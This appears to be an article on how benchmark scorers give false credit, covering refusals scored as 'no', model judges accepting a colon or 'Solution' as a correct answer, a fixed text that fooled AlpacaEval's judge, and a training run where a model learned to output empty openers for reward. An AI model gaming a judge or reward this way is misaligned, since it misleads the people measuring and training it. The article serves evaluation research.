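System A looks weak but general. System B may be very good at yes/no questions and useless at everything else, or the scorer may be crediting something other than correct answers. On ClinicalBench, C7's template refusals produced the same score profile as System B's.

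Even a good system can have a suspiciously high score in one category. ClinicalBench's routed system scored far higher on change questions than in any other category, although the physician judged none of its audited change answers fully correct. Stinard reports that the change score fell from 96.7% to 30.0% when the system had to guess each question's type, while no other category fell by more than 10 points. When the type is right, the search step labels each drug as added, removed or continued, and the keyword rule looks for "added" and "removed". The model probably earned much of its credit by repeating those labels, though a wrong guess also deprived it of the comparison it needed to answer, which may explain part of the drop.

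A precise average can hide extreme results in individual categories. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) examines a system that looks for particular clauses in contracts. For 2,938 questions, the contract had no such clause and the system should have returned nothing. It returned something for 45.4% of them, with a 95% interval of 43.3% to 47.9%. But in six categories it returned something every time, including on all 95 questions about non-disparagement clauses. The narrow interval doesn't reflect this variation because it measures only uncertainty about the average.

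The score for each category needs its own interval, especially when the category has only 20 or 30 items. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. If a system gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ items right, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. System A's 5 out of 25 on reasons gives an interval of 9% to 39%, so its other scores could easily reflect the same underlying ability. But 25 items are enough to expose an extreme. A system that gets all 25 right has an interval of 87% to 100%. With nine categories there is also about a 37% chance that at least one interval misses the true rate, if each misses independently 5% of the time. One odd category is therefore a reason to look further and not yet a finding.

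A breakdown by category can't show whether a high score in one category reflects real skill or a scoring artifact, since a program built only to answer yes/no questions would have the same profile as System B. It also can't reveal false credit spread evenly across categories. For example, the extractor that read the pronoun "I" as an answer option probably affected every subject about equally.

A category may also mix questions that the scorer marks by different rules. ClinicalBench marked each category by its own rule, so all of C7's false credit appeared in one row of the table. If Stinard had grouped the same 400 questions by medical specialty, with the negation questions spread evenly, C7 would have scored about 27% in every specialty and looked like System A. It is safer to group questions by their reference answer ("yes", "no" or anything else) or by the part of the scoring program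 that marked them.

### Count the abstentions that earned credit

To tell a specialist from a scoring artifact, one can sort each category's outputs into answers and abstentions and count how many of each earned credit. If the reference is "no" for 49 of the 50 yes/no questions, either of the following systems could have produced System B's scores.

| System and items | Answers that earned credit | Abstentions that earned credit |
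|---|---|---|
| Specialist, yes/no items | 49 of 50 | No abstentions |
| Specialist, other items | No answers | 0 of 150 |
| Template refusal, yes/no items | No answers | 49 of 50 |
| Template refusal, other items | No answers | 0 of 150 |

All of these questions have answers, so no abstention should earn credit. The template earned it on 98% of the yes/no items, which can only be a scoring error. (Unanswerable items need a separate table, because abstentions on them should earn credit.)

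The same counts split the headline score into two parts. If $k$ is the share of items that a system answers, $g$ the share of those answers that earn credit and $q$ the share of abstentions that earn credit, then

$$S = k\,g + (1-k)\,q$$

For the specialist, $S = 0.25 \times 0.98 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.245$. For the template, $k = 0$, so the whole score comes from $q$. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) reports $k$, which it calls coverage, alongside accuracy on the inputs the system answered. It leaves accuracy undefined when the system answers nothing. A blank accuracy entry for C7 would have been much harder to misread than 27.2%.

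Abstentions are easy to find if the system uses a fixed template for them. Listing the distinct outputs by frequency would put C7's template at the top. Finding abstentions with varied wording requires a word list or a model, and both make mistakes. The Korean word list that Khoeurn and colleagues used had a chance-corrected agreement with human ratings of 0.675, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.83.

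*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) used a model to identify abstentions, and its labels agreed with human labels on 89% of 200 responses. The model labelled 44% of the responses as abstentions and humans labelled 46%, so its errors nearly cancelled out overall, but they may not within a category. It sometimes failed to count a reply as an abstention when the reply rejected a question's premise with a plain negation, and a search for "no" would credit such replies. Someone should therefore read the short negative replies, however the model labels them.

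Benchmarks should report separate counts of empty and unreadable outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning, marked both missing responses and replies that reached no conclusion as wrong, but also reported how often each occurred. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 model judges give the same verdict when the instructions are reworded, and recorded refusals separately from unreadable output. One judge refused about a quarter of the questions on medical passages, while most refused none. If the study had counted refusal as a verdict, a judge that refused every question would have received a perfect consistency score.

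Cross-tabulating category and response type catches only abstentions that were given credit. It misses irrelevant answers that contain the keyword. For example, a search for "no" would credit "No fever was recorded" even if the question was about diabetes.

### Score a system that does nothing

Anyone who has the scorer can test it without running a model. They can score a file that gives the same null response to every item, then break the result down by category. An empty string is the obvious response to try first. Others worth trying are the system's own error messages, a typical model refusal, the single words "yes" and "no", the letter A and a copy of the question.

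A test for false credit has to use refusals worded as real systems word them. On ClinicalBench, "Nothing relevant found" would presumably score 0%, but C7's actual refusal template scored 27.2%. A score of zero therefore shows only that the tested wording receives no false credit.

A high null score shows only that a system could earn false credit. The empty-reference bug in AutoMem's scorer, for example, would have helped a system that returned nothing far more than it helped AutoMem. Subtracting the null score from every system's score would therefore overcorrect.

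Bellibatlu and colleagues found serious faults in their own benchmark this way. An early version of JudgeSense put the correct option first in every two-way comparison, so a judge that always answered "A" looked the same as a perfect one. They withdrew that version after reviewers criticised it and rebuilt the benchmark from human-labelled data, but then found three more faults:

- The program rotated through pairs of instruction wordings in step with the alternation of true and false statements, so the wording gave away the answer.
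- Some responses appeared in several comparisons with contradictory labels, so a judge that reasoned correctly and consistently would have been marked wrong on nearly half the preference items.
- A step that removed an advantage for longer answers created a difference in difficulty. Annotators had been unanimous on 16% of the items in one group and 54% in the other.

Every check that existed at the time had missed all three faults. The researchers found them by working out what a rule with no understanding would score, and by looking for anything in the files that predicted the answer. These faults were in the items rather than in a keyword rule, but the same approach can expose both kinds.

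Bellibatlu and colleagues advise benchmark authors to "report what nothing scores on it, with an interval and a support count". The support count is the number of items behind the figure. Their own results on two tasks show why it matters:

| Rule with no understanding | Choosing the more relevant passage | Choosing the preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 50.0% of 500 | 50.0% of 260 |
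| Choose the longer text | 48.2% of 494 | 50.8% of 256 |
| Choose the text that shares more words with the query | 54.0% of 252 | – |

Chance is 50%, so the current version looks sound. But the word-overlap rule tied on about half the comparisons, and its interval on the rest is 47.8% to 60.0%, so word overlap may still give a small clue. Testing the opposite of each rule is also useful. In an earlier build, the wrong passages shared so many words with the query that choosing the passage with *less* overlap did far better than chance.

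A model's score can also be compared with the score from giving the same answer every time. On a task that asked judges to rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, a judge that always answered 4 would have matched the human rating 34.8% of the time. The best of the 25 real judges matched it 45.2% of the time.

### Read the credited answers

Reading outputs is slow, so the reader should use the earlier checks to identify suspicious categories, then take a random sample of the *credited* outputs in each. If one credited output in ten is wrong, a sample of 29 from a large category has a 95% chance of including at least one error. In C7, reading a single credited output would almost certainly have revealed an error. A general audit can easily miss the problem, as ClinicalBench's did by leaving out C7's outputs. The reader should also check a few credited outputs from ordinary-looking categories,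 because false credit may be spread evenly across the benchmark.

A small audit by hand can estimate how often a filter's flags are right. When Kashif and colleagues checked their refusal filter this way, its flags were right 94% of the time, with an interval of 85% to 98%. The reader wasn't told which model had written each reply or which phrase the filter had matched. But reading only flagged replies can't reveal refusals that the filter misses, such as the ones with curly apostrophes. Similarly, reading only credited outputs can't reveal false denials.

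To detect false credit, a reader needs the model's raw output as well as the answer the scorer extracted from it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes two models with very low scores on 500 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Foundation-Sec scored 1.0% and Gemma-4 scored 4.0%, while the median for their peers was 91.9%. In both cases the scorer had usually found no answer letter. The raw outputs showed that Foundation-Sec had returned nothing on 490 questions, while Gemma-4 had repeatedly copied the placeholder "ANSWER: X" from the prompt. A better extractor wouldn't have helped, because neither set of outputs contained the missing answers. The raw output is also worth reading when a score is far above those of similar systems.

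People who check answers by reading them can also misjudge them. A fluent wrong answer can persuade a reader who doesn't know the subject, and experts can disagree, as ClinicalBench's physicians did.

### Mark the answers again with a stricter scorer

A stricter scorer checks for what the task requires. If the task is to call a tool, for example, the scorer can require a call that software could run. Ideally, it marks the same saved outputs as the old scorer, so that only the marking changes. If the old scorer errs only by giving false credit and the stricter one errs only by wrongly denying credit, the true accuracy lies between the two scores.

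The VectraYX models show how widely the results of a keyword rule and a strict check can differ. These small Spanish-language cybersecurity models are designed to use tools such as a vulnerability database or a command line. To call a tool, a model must write a special marker, then a block of structured text with the tool's name and arguments. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) compared two of the models, the 600M (about 660 million parameters) and the 1B (about 1.1 billion). They scored 0.660 and 0.650, respectively, on the project's tool-use test. The test had 200 prompts when *VectraYX-Nano* (Santillana, 2026) introduced it. If it still had 200, the two models' results would differ by only two prompts.

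In ordinary use, the 600M model wrote valid commands, while the 1B model produced disconnected prose. According to Santillana, the scoring code could credit any reply that contained the expected tool's name, even if the model had not called the tool.

Santillana then built a stricter check under conditions favorable to the models. It used real examples from their training data, with the original instructions listing the tools and the required format. At each step the program took the model's most likely next word, to remove randomness. A reply passed only if it contained a well-formed tool call. The 600M model passed on 6 of 6 examples, usually with a sensible command that differed from the one in its training data. The 1B model passed on none, in runs of four to six examples at two stages of its training. Its probability of starting a reply with the tool-call marker was between 1 in 10,000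 and 1 in 100,000.

Samples this small can only establish a large difference. The Wilson interval is 61% to 100% for 6 of 6 and 0% to 49% for 0 of 4. Santillana later ran larger tests, using a different saved version of the 1B model that had the same problem.

| Test | 600M | 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original keyword score | 0.660 | 0.650 |
| Well-formed calls on training examples | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 to 6 |
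| Passes on all 269 training examples | 92.6% | 10.0% |
| Attempted a call on new prompts that needed one | 166 of 166 | 1 of 166 |
| Passes on new prompts that needed no call | 19 of 71 | 40 of 71 |

The last row shows the always-refuse problem again. The 1B model did better on prompts that needed no tool call because it almost never made one. It would have passed all 71 if the test hadn't also required a usable reply. The 600M model often called a tool when it shouldn't have, so its high scores on the other tests don't make it a good assistant.

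Santillana describes the 10.0% as the share of examples with a well-formed call, but also writes that the 1B produced a readable call on only 5 of the 269 examples, which is under 2%. The other passes may be examples where the right response was not to call a tool, in which case even the strict check gave the 1B credit for inaction.

The evidence that the 1B can't call tools is strong, but the evidence about its keyword score is weaker. The 0.650 comes from old project records, and the scores in another record for the same line of models never rise above about 0.085. Santillana doesn't explain the difference and treats it as another reason to distrust the test. The explanation for the false credit comes from the scoring code, not from an inspection of the 1B's credited replies. The strict check also used different prompts and software from the original test, so it didn't rescore the same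 outputs. One person built the models, wrote the tests and reported the results, and each keyword score comes from a single run.

Santillana concludes that keyword scorers "fail open", meaning they give credit when they shouldn't. The project's own tests also made the opposite error. After Santillana retrained the 1B model to call tools, one test found no calls in eight replies that all contained valid ones, because the software had deleted the special markers before searching for them. Santillana counts this as another case of failing open, although the test wrongly denied credit.

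A scoring rule that is too strict can also make a score too low. Both the 600M and the retrained 1B tended to shorten search phrases, for example looking up "gitlab" when the prompt asked about "gitlab cve", and the strict scorer rejected these calls. Accepting part of the phrase raises the 600M's pass rate on prompts that needed a call from 42.8% to 47.0%, and the retrained 1B's from 53.6% to 59.0%. The retrained 1B scores higher under both rules, but reporting both results shows readers how much the pass rates depend on the rule's strictness.

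Another error in the new scorer did change the models' ranking. The scorer was supposed to check that a call contained the right argument, such as the vulnerability named in the prompt, but it accepted any non-empty text, so a call naming the wrong vulnerability could pass. On calls with a fixed set of arguments, this put the 600M model ahead of the retrained 1B model, 72.6% to 65.2%. When Santillana corrected the check and rescored the same replies, the 600M model fell behind, 47.4% to 54.1%.

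## Does a model judge solve the problem?

A model judge solves part of the problem because it can accept correct answers whose wording a keyword or pattern rule would reject. But model judges have accepted a lone colon as the answer to a mathematics problem, and they sometimes give refusals partial marks. The rate of such errors varies greatly between judges and can be very high even in judges that do well on ordinary answers.

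### Correct answers that rules reject

Pattern rules can miss enough correct answers to change how models rank. In the 36-model comparison mentioned earlier, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that the rule understated Qwen-3 32B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 23.8 points, which moved the model down about 18 places. Gemma-3 4B rose about six places although its own score barely changed, because the rule lowered its competitors' scores more.

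Qwen lost 23.3 points to answers that the rule extracted but failed to match, and only 0.5 to replies it couldn't parse. Similarly, on questions about a passage, the Gemma-3 models followed the requested format almost perfectly but still lost 12 to 31 points, often because their final answers were wordier than the reference. Sending only the unparsed replies to a better scorer therefore raised the share of correct marks on these questions from 73.0% to just 75.2%, while using the better scorer for every reply raised it to 89.2%.

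Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, report an even larger error in their own scorer. They tested five small models on 500 four-option school science questions from ARC-Challenge. In one prompt, they told the models to reason step by step and then give the letter on the last line. The scorer gave credit only if the reply, or its last line, began with the correct letter, so a reply ending "The answer is B" failed even when B was correct.

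| Prompt and scoring method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, original rule | 14.2% |
| Step-by-step prompt, search for phrases such as "Answer: B" | 75.5% |
| Step-by-step prompt, model adds a final letter | 80.8% |
| Four other prompts, original rule | 79.6% |

The two repairs raised accuracy by 61 and 67 points. Under the original rule, all five models had scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which strongly suggested that the scoring was at fault. The second repair changed slightly more than the scoring, because each model had to produce one new letter after its saved reasoning. That mattered most for Qwen-2.5 7B, whose replies sometimes repeated until they hit the length limit. It scored 71.0% with the phrase search and 89.6% with the added letter. Neither repair used a model judge, so this case is stronger evidence against the original rule than for using judges.

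When the false-denial rate differs between two conditions, scores can also show a difference in accuracy that doesn't exist. In a side test for *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) had a small model answer synthetic questions with and without a wrong hint. The scorer passed 154 of 400 answers without the hint and 0 of 400 with it, an apparent drop in accuracy of 38.5 percentage points. But every rejected reply gave the right answer, followed by a citation marker that the prompt had asked for. When the researchers deleted the marker and rescored the answers with the same scorer, all 800 passed. The hint had changed how often the model added the marker but not how often it was right. The false-denial rate $\beta$ was 61.5% without the hint and 100% with it.

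In another run, the scorer rejected answers such as "115 students" because the list of accepted answers contained only the bare number. After the results were known, an AI reviewer found that six of the 12 rejected answers had the right number. Counting them would raise the score from 24 to 30 out of 36. Pagadala and colleagues scored their main experiment with both a model judge and a text-matching rule, and the two largely agreed. When a user insisted on a wrong answer, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 32.9 points according to the judge and 30.8 points according to the rule.

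### Are models really sensitive to the wording of a prompt?

Researchers have often found that small changes to a prompt produce large changes in a model's score. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this variation comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the prompt for each. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under a model judge, it averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point.

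The ranking of models also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of prompts for the same four open models. A value of 1 means the models rank in the same order under every prompt, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

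Hua and colleagues also give higher figures for the judge, including 0.90 on GPQA, but those figures include three commercial models that the conventional method didn't cover. Comparing both methods on the same four models is fairer, and a good deal of instability remains on GPQA in that comparison.

The conventional method on these three benchmarks chose the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. It used neither a keyword search nor a written reply, so some of the improvement may come simply from scoring written replies. On MATH, where a program simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, the rule-based method and the model judge were equally stable, each with a correlation of 0.96.

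Human annotators found that some of the sensitivity to prompts was real. They marked 600 answers for each benchmark, covering 50 questions and all 12 prompts. On GPQA, 48% of the questions had answers that were right with some prompts and wrong with others.

### Some judges do worse than a pattern rule

Replacing a rule with a model doesn't guarantee more accurate scoring. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured how often various scorers agreed with reference labels. Some of their results follow, in percent.

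| Scorer | ARC-Challenge | CoQA (questions about a passage) | MATH | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule | 89.0 | 67.0 | 73.3 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B as judge | 50.2 | 75.2 | 58.7 | 77.6 |
| JudgeLM 33B | 65.4 | 31.8 | 45.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen-3 14B as judge | 99.1 | 80.9 | 93.6 | 90.5 |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | 99.4 | 88.2 | 93.7 | 89.8 |

JudgeLM was built for judging, yet its largest version did worse than the pattern rule on 14 of the 15 tasks. Qwen-3 14B, a general-purpose model, beat the rule on all 15. The reference labels came from another language model, so the comparison could favour scorers that make the same mistakes as that model. Its high agreement with human markers limits how large this bias could be.

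The AIME column shows why a scorer's accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. JudgeLM's two smaller versions and both versions of BLEURT, an older similarity measure, each agreed with 80.0% of the labels. Probably about 80% of the answers were wrong and these scorers rejected nearly every answer. A scorer that marks everything incorrect will have high accuracy on a hard benchmark, much as a system that always refuses will score well on a test of unanswerable questions.

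BERT-as-a-Judge, the study's own scorer, is a small classifier with 210 million parameters. The researchers trained it on about a million answers labelled by the larger model. It takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor, so the computation a large judge requires is no longer a decisive reason to use pattern rules, at least for English questions with definite answers.

### A colon can count as a correct answer

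A judge with high agreement on ordinary answers may still accept an empty one. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, its reference answer and a response, and asked for a yes-or-no verdict. One question asked how much money Ali has if he starts with $21 and Leila gives him half of her $100. The reference answer was 71, but many judges accepted a response consisting only of the word "Solution".

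The researchers tried ten such responses on five sets of questions. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were phrases that might open an answer: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution" in four languages. None of them answers a question, so every yes wrongly gives credit. The table shows how often some of the judges output yes. GSM8K is the set of school arithmetic problems described earlier, and the last two columns cover all ten responses and all five sets.

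| Judge | Colon, GSM8K | "Thought process:", GSM8K | Average | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 89.2% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.8% | 90.9% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 21.1% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.1% | 14.7% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 0.7% | 37.9% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 16.9% | 34.0% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

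These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and the rates don't carry over to current models. They do show that an ordinary accuracy check can miss large differences in how often judges accept empty responses. Qwen2.5 72B had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.88 with human markers on real answers, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.90, but it accepted empty responses more than four times as often.

The exact wording of a response can decide a model judge's result, as it can with keyword rules. General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME problems and "Solution" on 0.1%. Results also vary with the type of question. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of MATH problems but never did so on a set of questions from many subjects.

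In the first version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest judges sometimes solve the problem themselves. Such a judge calculates that Ali has $71, matches its own answer to the reference of 71 and outputs "yes" without properly checking the response. A later experiment fits this hypothesis well. When they removed the question from the prompt, so that the judge could no longer solve the problem, Qwen2.5 72B's average rate of false credit fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH.

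Self-solving can't be the whole explanation, because on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Removing the question also makes the judge less accurate when it needs the question to interpret the answer. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a version of their classifier without the questions, it did just as well on mathematics, but its accuracy on questions about a passage fell from 89.2% to 84.2%.

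Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help either. Qwen2.5 72B's overall rate of false credit fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues had much more success with retraining. They started from an existing collection of 160,000 responses labelled right or wrong. For 20,000 of the questions, they had a model write a step-by-step answer, kept only its first sentence and labelled that sentence wrong. A typical example is the statement that the problem requires finding the average of some donations. They then trained Qwen2.5 7B on all 180,000 examples.

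| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Average false credit | Highest rate | Agreement with human markers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Trained on the original 160,000 | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Trained with 20,000 openings added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Ordinary training produced most of the improvement. The added examples then removed nearly all the remaining false credit and left agreement on real answers almost unchanged. None of the ten test responses appeared among the added examples, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases.

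### When a faulty judge supplies the reward

The researchers discovered the problem when a reinforcement learning run went wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge rewards some of them, and training makes answers like those more likely. The judge in this run was Qwen2.5 72B. Early on, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (short pieces of text). Many were just "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge consistently rewarded them.

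The error rates defined earlier show why this can happen. Let $\alpha_0$ be the rate at which the judge accepts some null response, and let $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the model's real attempts. Training favours the null response if

$$\alpha_0 > (1-\beta)\,\theta + \alpha\,(1-\theta)$$

Suppose a model solves 70% of its problems, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of its right answers and wrongly accepts 10% of its wrong ones. The model's average reward is then 0.695. As a judge, Qwen2.5 72B accepted the response "Solution" on 90.5% of GSM8K problems, so on similar problems the model would get a higher reward by answering "Solution" every time than by trying to solve them.

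On a benchmark, the same fault would only inflate the score of a system that already produced such responses. In training, the fault also makes them more common, as it did in the arithmetic experiment mentioned earlier, where a checker rewarded any response containing "python".

### Judging without a reference answer

A judge without a reference answer can be open to a different kind of attack. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a model judge compares two replies to an instruction, one from the system under test and one from a baseline model, and picks the better one. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted the same fixed text as the reply to every instruction. Its win rate was 86.5% after the benchmark's adjustment for length.

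Unlike an ordinary refusal, the text imitated the structure of the judge's prompt, which confused the judge about what it was comparing. An automated search then improved the wording. The result shows what a determined attacker could do to a judge of that period, but not how often "No relevant records found" would win.

### Refusals that earn partial marks

A refusal can earn some credit from a model judge even when nobody attacks the judge. *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) tested whether a written profile of a person helps a model predict how that person behaved, using 14 subjects who had written autobiographies. Five model judges compared each prediction with a passage the predicting model hadn't seen and gave the prediction a mark from 1 to 5. A mark of 1 meant "refuses or off-base", 2 meant a wrong prediction, and 3 meant the right area of behaviour but the wrong outcome.

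A search for refusal phrases found 192 refusals. They should all have scored 1, but their mean score was 1.27, with 9.4% averaging at least 2.0 across the judges and 3.1% at least 3.0. Gulaya noticed that refusals tended to score higher when they included related facts or specified what information was missing. A reply without a prediction of what a nurse did in one war, but with details of her work in another, seems better informed than "I don't know".

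A follow-up check makes the explanation less certain. Refusals scored about 0.2 points higher when a memory system had given the model facts, but quoting those facts in the refusal made no detectable difference. The style of the refusal may matter more than its content. In a wider search, 14.3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals scored at least 2.0, compared with 26.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Sonnet's refusals often gave a plausible account before declining to commit to it.

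Some judges also gave correct answers too little credit. When Gulaya added generic padding to the correct passage, the three Claude judges still awarded 5.00, but GPT-4o averaged 3.35. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.20, lower than the 2.85 it gave to the passage's first sentence alone, and Gulaya left it out of the main panel. No human marked the predictions, and Gulaya built the profile system being tested.

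### Manipulations that didn't work

*Gaming the Answer Matcher*, the January 2026 study of vague and long-winded replies, reached a more favourable conclusion about judges that have a reference answer. It also tested replies that began with the correct answer and later contradicted it. Like the two tactics described earlier, these usually lowered the average score.

Some of the fall in scores may reflect worse answers rather than careful judging. One model, asked about the spectrum of a lithium ion, normally answered that each wavelength is one-ninth of the corresponding hydrogen wavelength. When told to be vague if unsure, it wrote that the wavelengths are often shorter by a factor related to the square of the atomic number. A marker could reasonably reject the second answer.

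The study's detailed figures are also less uniform than its summary. When the tactic was to offer several answers on GPQA, the average score rose in 12 of 32 comparisons. The rises were small, and the largest, 0.30 standard deviations, came from Gemma-2 2B, a small judge that was much more lenient than the others on these questions.

The study offers only weak support for its conclusion that yes-or-no marking resists manipulation better than marking on a scale from 0 to 1. The same tactic succeeded 0% to 9.4% of the time with yes-or-no marks and 13.0% to 48.9% of the time on the scale, but success was defined differently for each. With yes-or-no marks, the manipulation had to turn a rejected answer into an accepted one, while on the scale a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 was enough. Average scores, which don't have this problem, rose in 5 of 16 comparisons with yes-or-no marks and 7 of 16 on the scale.

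### Why the findings differ

Persuasive writing has less effect on a judge that has a reference answer, because the judge can check the reply against something fixed. The reference helps much less if the judge compares it with its own solution and neglects the reply. That may be why reference-based judges resisted vague answers in one study but accepted punctuation as an answer in the other.

Qwen2.5 7B was a judge in both experiments. When models offered several answers to GPQA questions, the tactic changed its verdict from reject to accept on at most 6.5% of the questions. It accepted the ten empty responses 12.6% of the time on average, and up to 31.0%. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because the prompts and questions differed and the 6.5% is a share of all questions, including those the model had already answered correctly. They are still consistent with the idea that a vague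 answer is easier to reject than a colon, because with a colon the judge sees only the question and the reference answer.

The marking scale affects the size of each error more than the total error. A yes-or-no judge can't give partial credit, so any refusal it wrongly accepts gets full marks. Gulaya's refusals averaged 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is 0.27 above the minimum, or about 7% of the range. A yes-or-no judge that accepted 7% of refusals would inflate the average by the same amount.

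How strongly a model is pushed to find a judge's weak spots probably matters most. The prompts in *Gaming the Answer Matcher* were fixed in advance and didn't adapt to the judge, whereas reinforcement learning reinforces whatever earns a reward. Even a simple search can find new weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million sentences for ones similar to their original phrases, and GPT-4o accepted one of them, "Let's do this step by step.", on 50.0% of GSM8K problems. The retrained judge's near-zero rates are for ten fixed responses, while a model in training can try many thousands.

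An ordinary benchmark may not involve such pressure, and the most relevant test is whether the judge rejects the refusals that the tested systems produce. The judges of harmful compliance discussed earlier varied widely in how well they classified safe replies, so one judge's result can't be assumed to hold for another. ClinicalBench's model judge never marked C7, so nobody knows whether it would have treated "No relevant knowledge graph edges found" as a statement that the patient didn't have the disease.

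## What should a benchmark's designers do to prevent it?

A benchmark's designers can prevent most false credit by requiring every system to state its answer in a fixed place, marking abstentions separately, and testing the scorer on useless outputs before release. These steps take little work. The main drawback is that correct answers in the wrong format lose credit.

### A scorer for short answers

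The scorer below is for questions with short answers, such as yes or no, a date or a name. The prompt includes an instruction to finish with a line beginning "ANSWER:" and to write "not stated" there if the documents don't contain the answer. Each item has fields for whether it is answerable, the type of answer it needs and the accepted answers.

```
check(item):                          # before any system runs
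    if item.answerable:
        stop if item.accepted is an empty list
        stop if clean(a) == "" for any a in item.accepted

mark(output, item):
    fields = cleaned text after each "ANSWER:" in output
    if there are no fields:
        if clean(output) in REFUSALS: return abstain(item)
        return 0, "unparseable"
    if the fields are not all the same:
        return 0, "several answers"

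    answer = fields[0]
    if answer == "not stated" or answer in REFUSALS:
        return abstain(item)
    value = parse(answer, item.type)  # one yes/no, one option, one date...
    if value is missing:
        return 0, "unparseable"
    if item.answerable and value in item.accepted:
        return 1, "answer"
    return 0, "answer"

abstain(item):
    if item.answerable: return 0, "abstention"
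    return 1, "abstention"
```

The first function catches the empty-reference bug that gave AutoMem 100% on one category. It must check the reference after cleaning, because cleaning can empty it. For example, a program that strips articles, as *SQuAD*'s does, turns the blood group "A" into an empty string. The cleaning step should also convert curly apostrophes to straight ones, and it must keep "no" and "not" when it deletes other common words.

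The second function returns a label as well as a mark, so designers can count abstentions and unreadable replies later without reclassifying every output.

Comparing the whole answer line with the reference catches negation in most short answers, since "not Paris" is a different string from "Paris". When a question asks for both a finding and its status, the prompt can request two lines, such as "FINDING: pneumonia" and "STATUS: absent", and the scorer can require both to match.

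A scorer that has to search free text needs an explicit check for negation. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that audits scores other benchmarks have already recorded. It searches an agent's messages for admissions that it hardcoded an answer, and a negation check keeps statements like "I won't hardcode this" from counting as admissions. A genuine admission settles the verdict only if other evidence shows that the agent neither computed the answer nor read it.

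An output with two conflicting answer lines gets no credit. A designer could instead grade only the last answer line, which would let a model correct itself while still counting only one answer per output. Either rule is reasonable if the prompt explains it. A list on a single line also gets no credit, because "Wood, stone" is not one of the options and "Paris, Lyon, Rome" does not match "Paris".

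### When "no" is the right answer

Suppose the question is "Does the patient have pneumonia?" and the correct answer is no. The reply "ANSWER: no" gets credit. The reply "No relevant records found" has no answer line, so the scorer checks it against a list of known refusals and marks it as an abstention, which gets no credit on an answerable question.

If a system puts the same template on the answer line, the result doesn't change, even if the template is missing from the list of refusals. The line isn't exactly "yes" or "no", so the scorer marks the reply unparseable and gives it no credit. On ClinicalBench, a refusal that the abstention gate missed could earn full credit. With an answer line, a gap in the list changes only the label, except on unanswerable items, where it denies credit to a proper abstention.

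Phrases such as "no evidence of pneumonia" and "no record of pneumonia" are harder to score, because a word list can't reliably distinguish a diagnosis that a doctor has ruled out from one that nobody checked. Designers can instead make the system choose between "yes", "no" and "not stated", as CliniCARE-Bench does.

Item wording matters too. If the question is "Do the notes mention a penicillin allergy?" and they don't, a system whose search failed and one that read every page will both answer "no", and no scoring method can distinguish them. Designers can reduce this risk by basing such items on an explicit statement in the notes, such as "denies chest pain".

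A program that writes "ANSWER: no" every time will still be right on every item whose answer is no. Designers can pair each such question with one whose answer is yes and give credit only when a system gets both right. The constant answer then scores zero, and a system that guesses at random scores 25%.

### A test suite to run before release

The scorer itself needs testing on outputs whose correct marks the designer already knows. The table does this with three invented questions:

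- A: "Did the town rebuild the bridge after the flood?" (No.)
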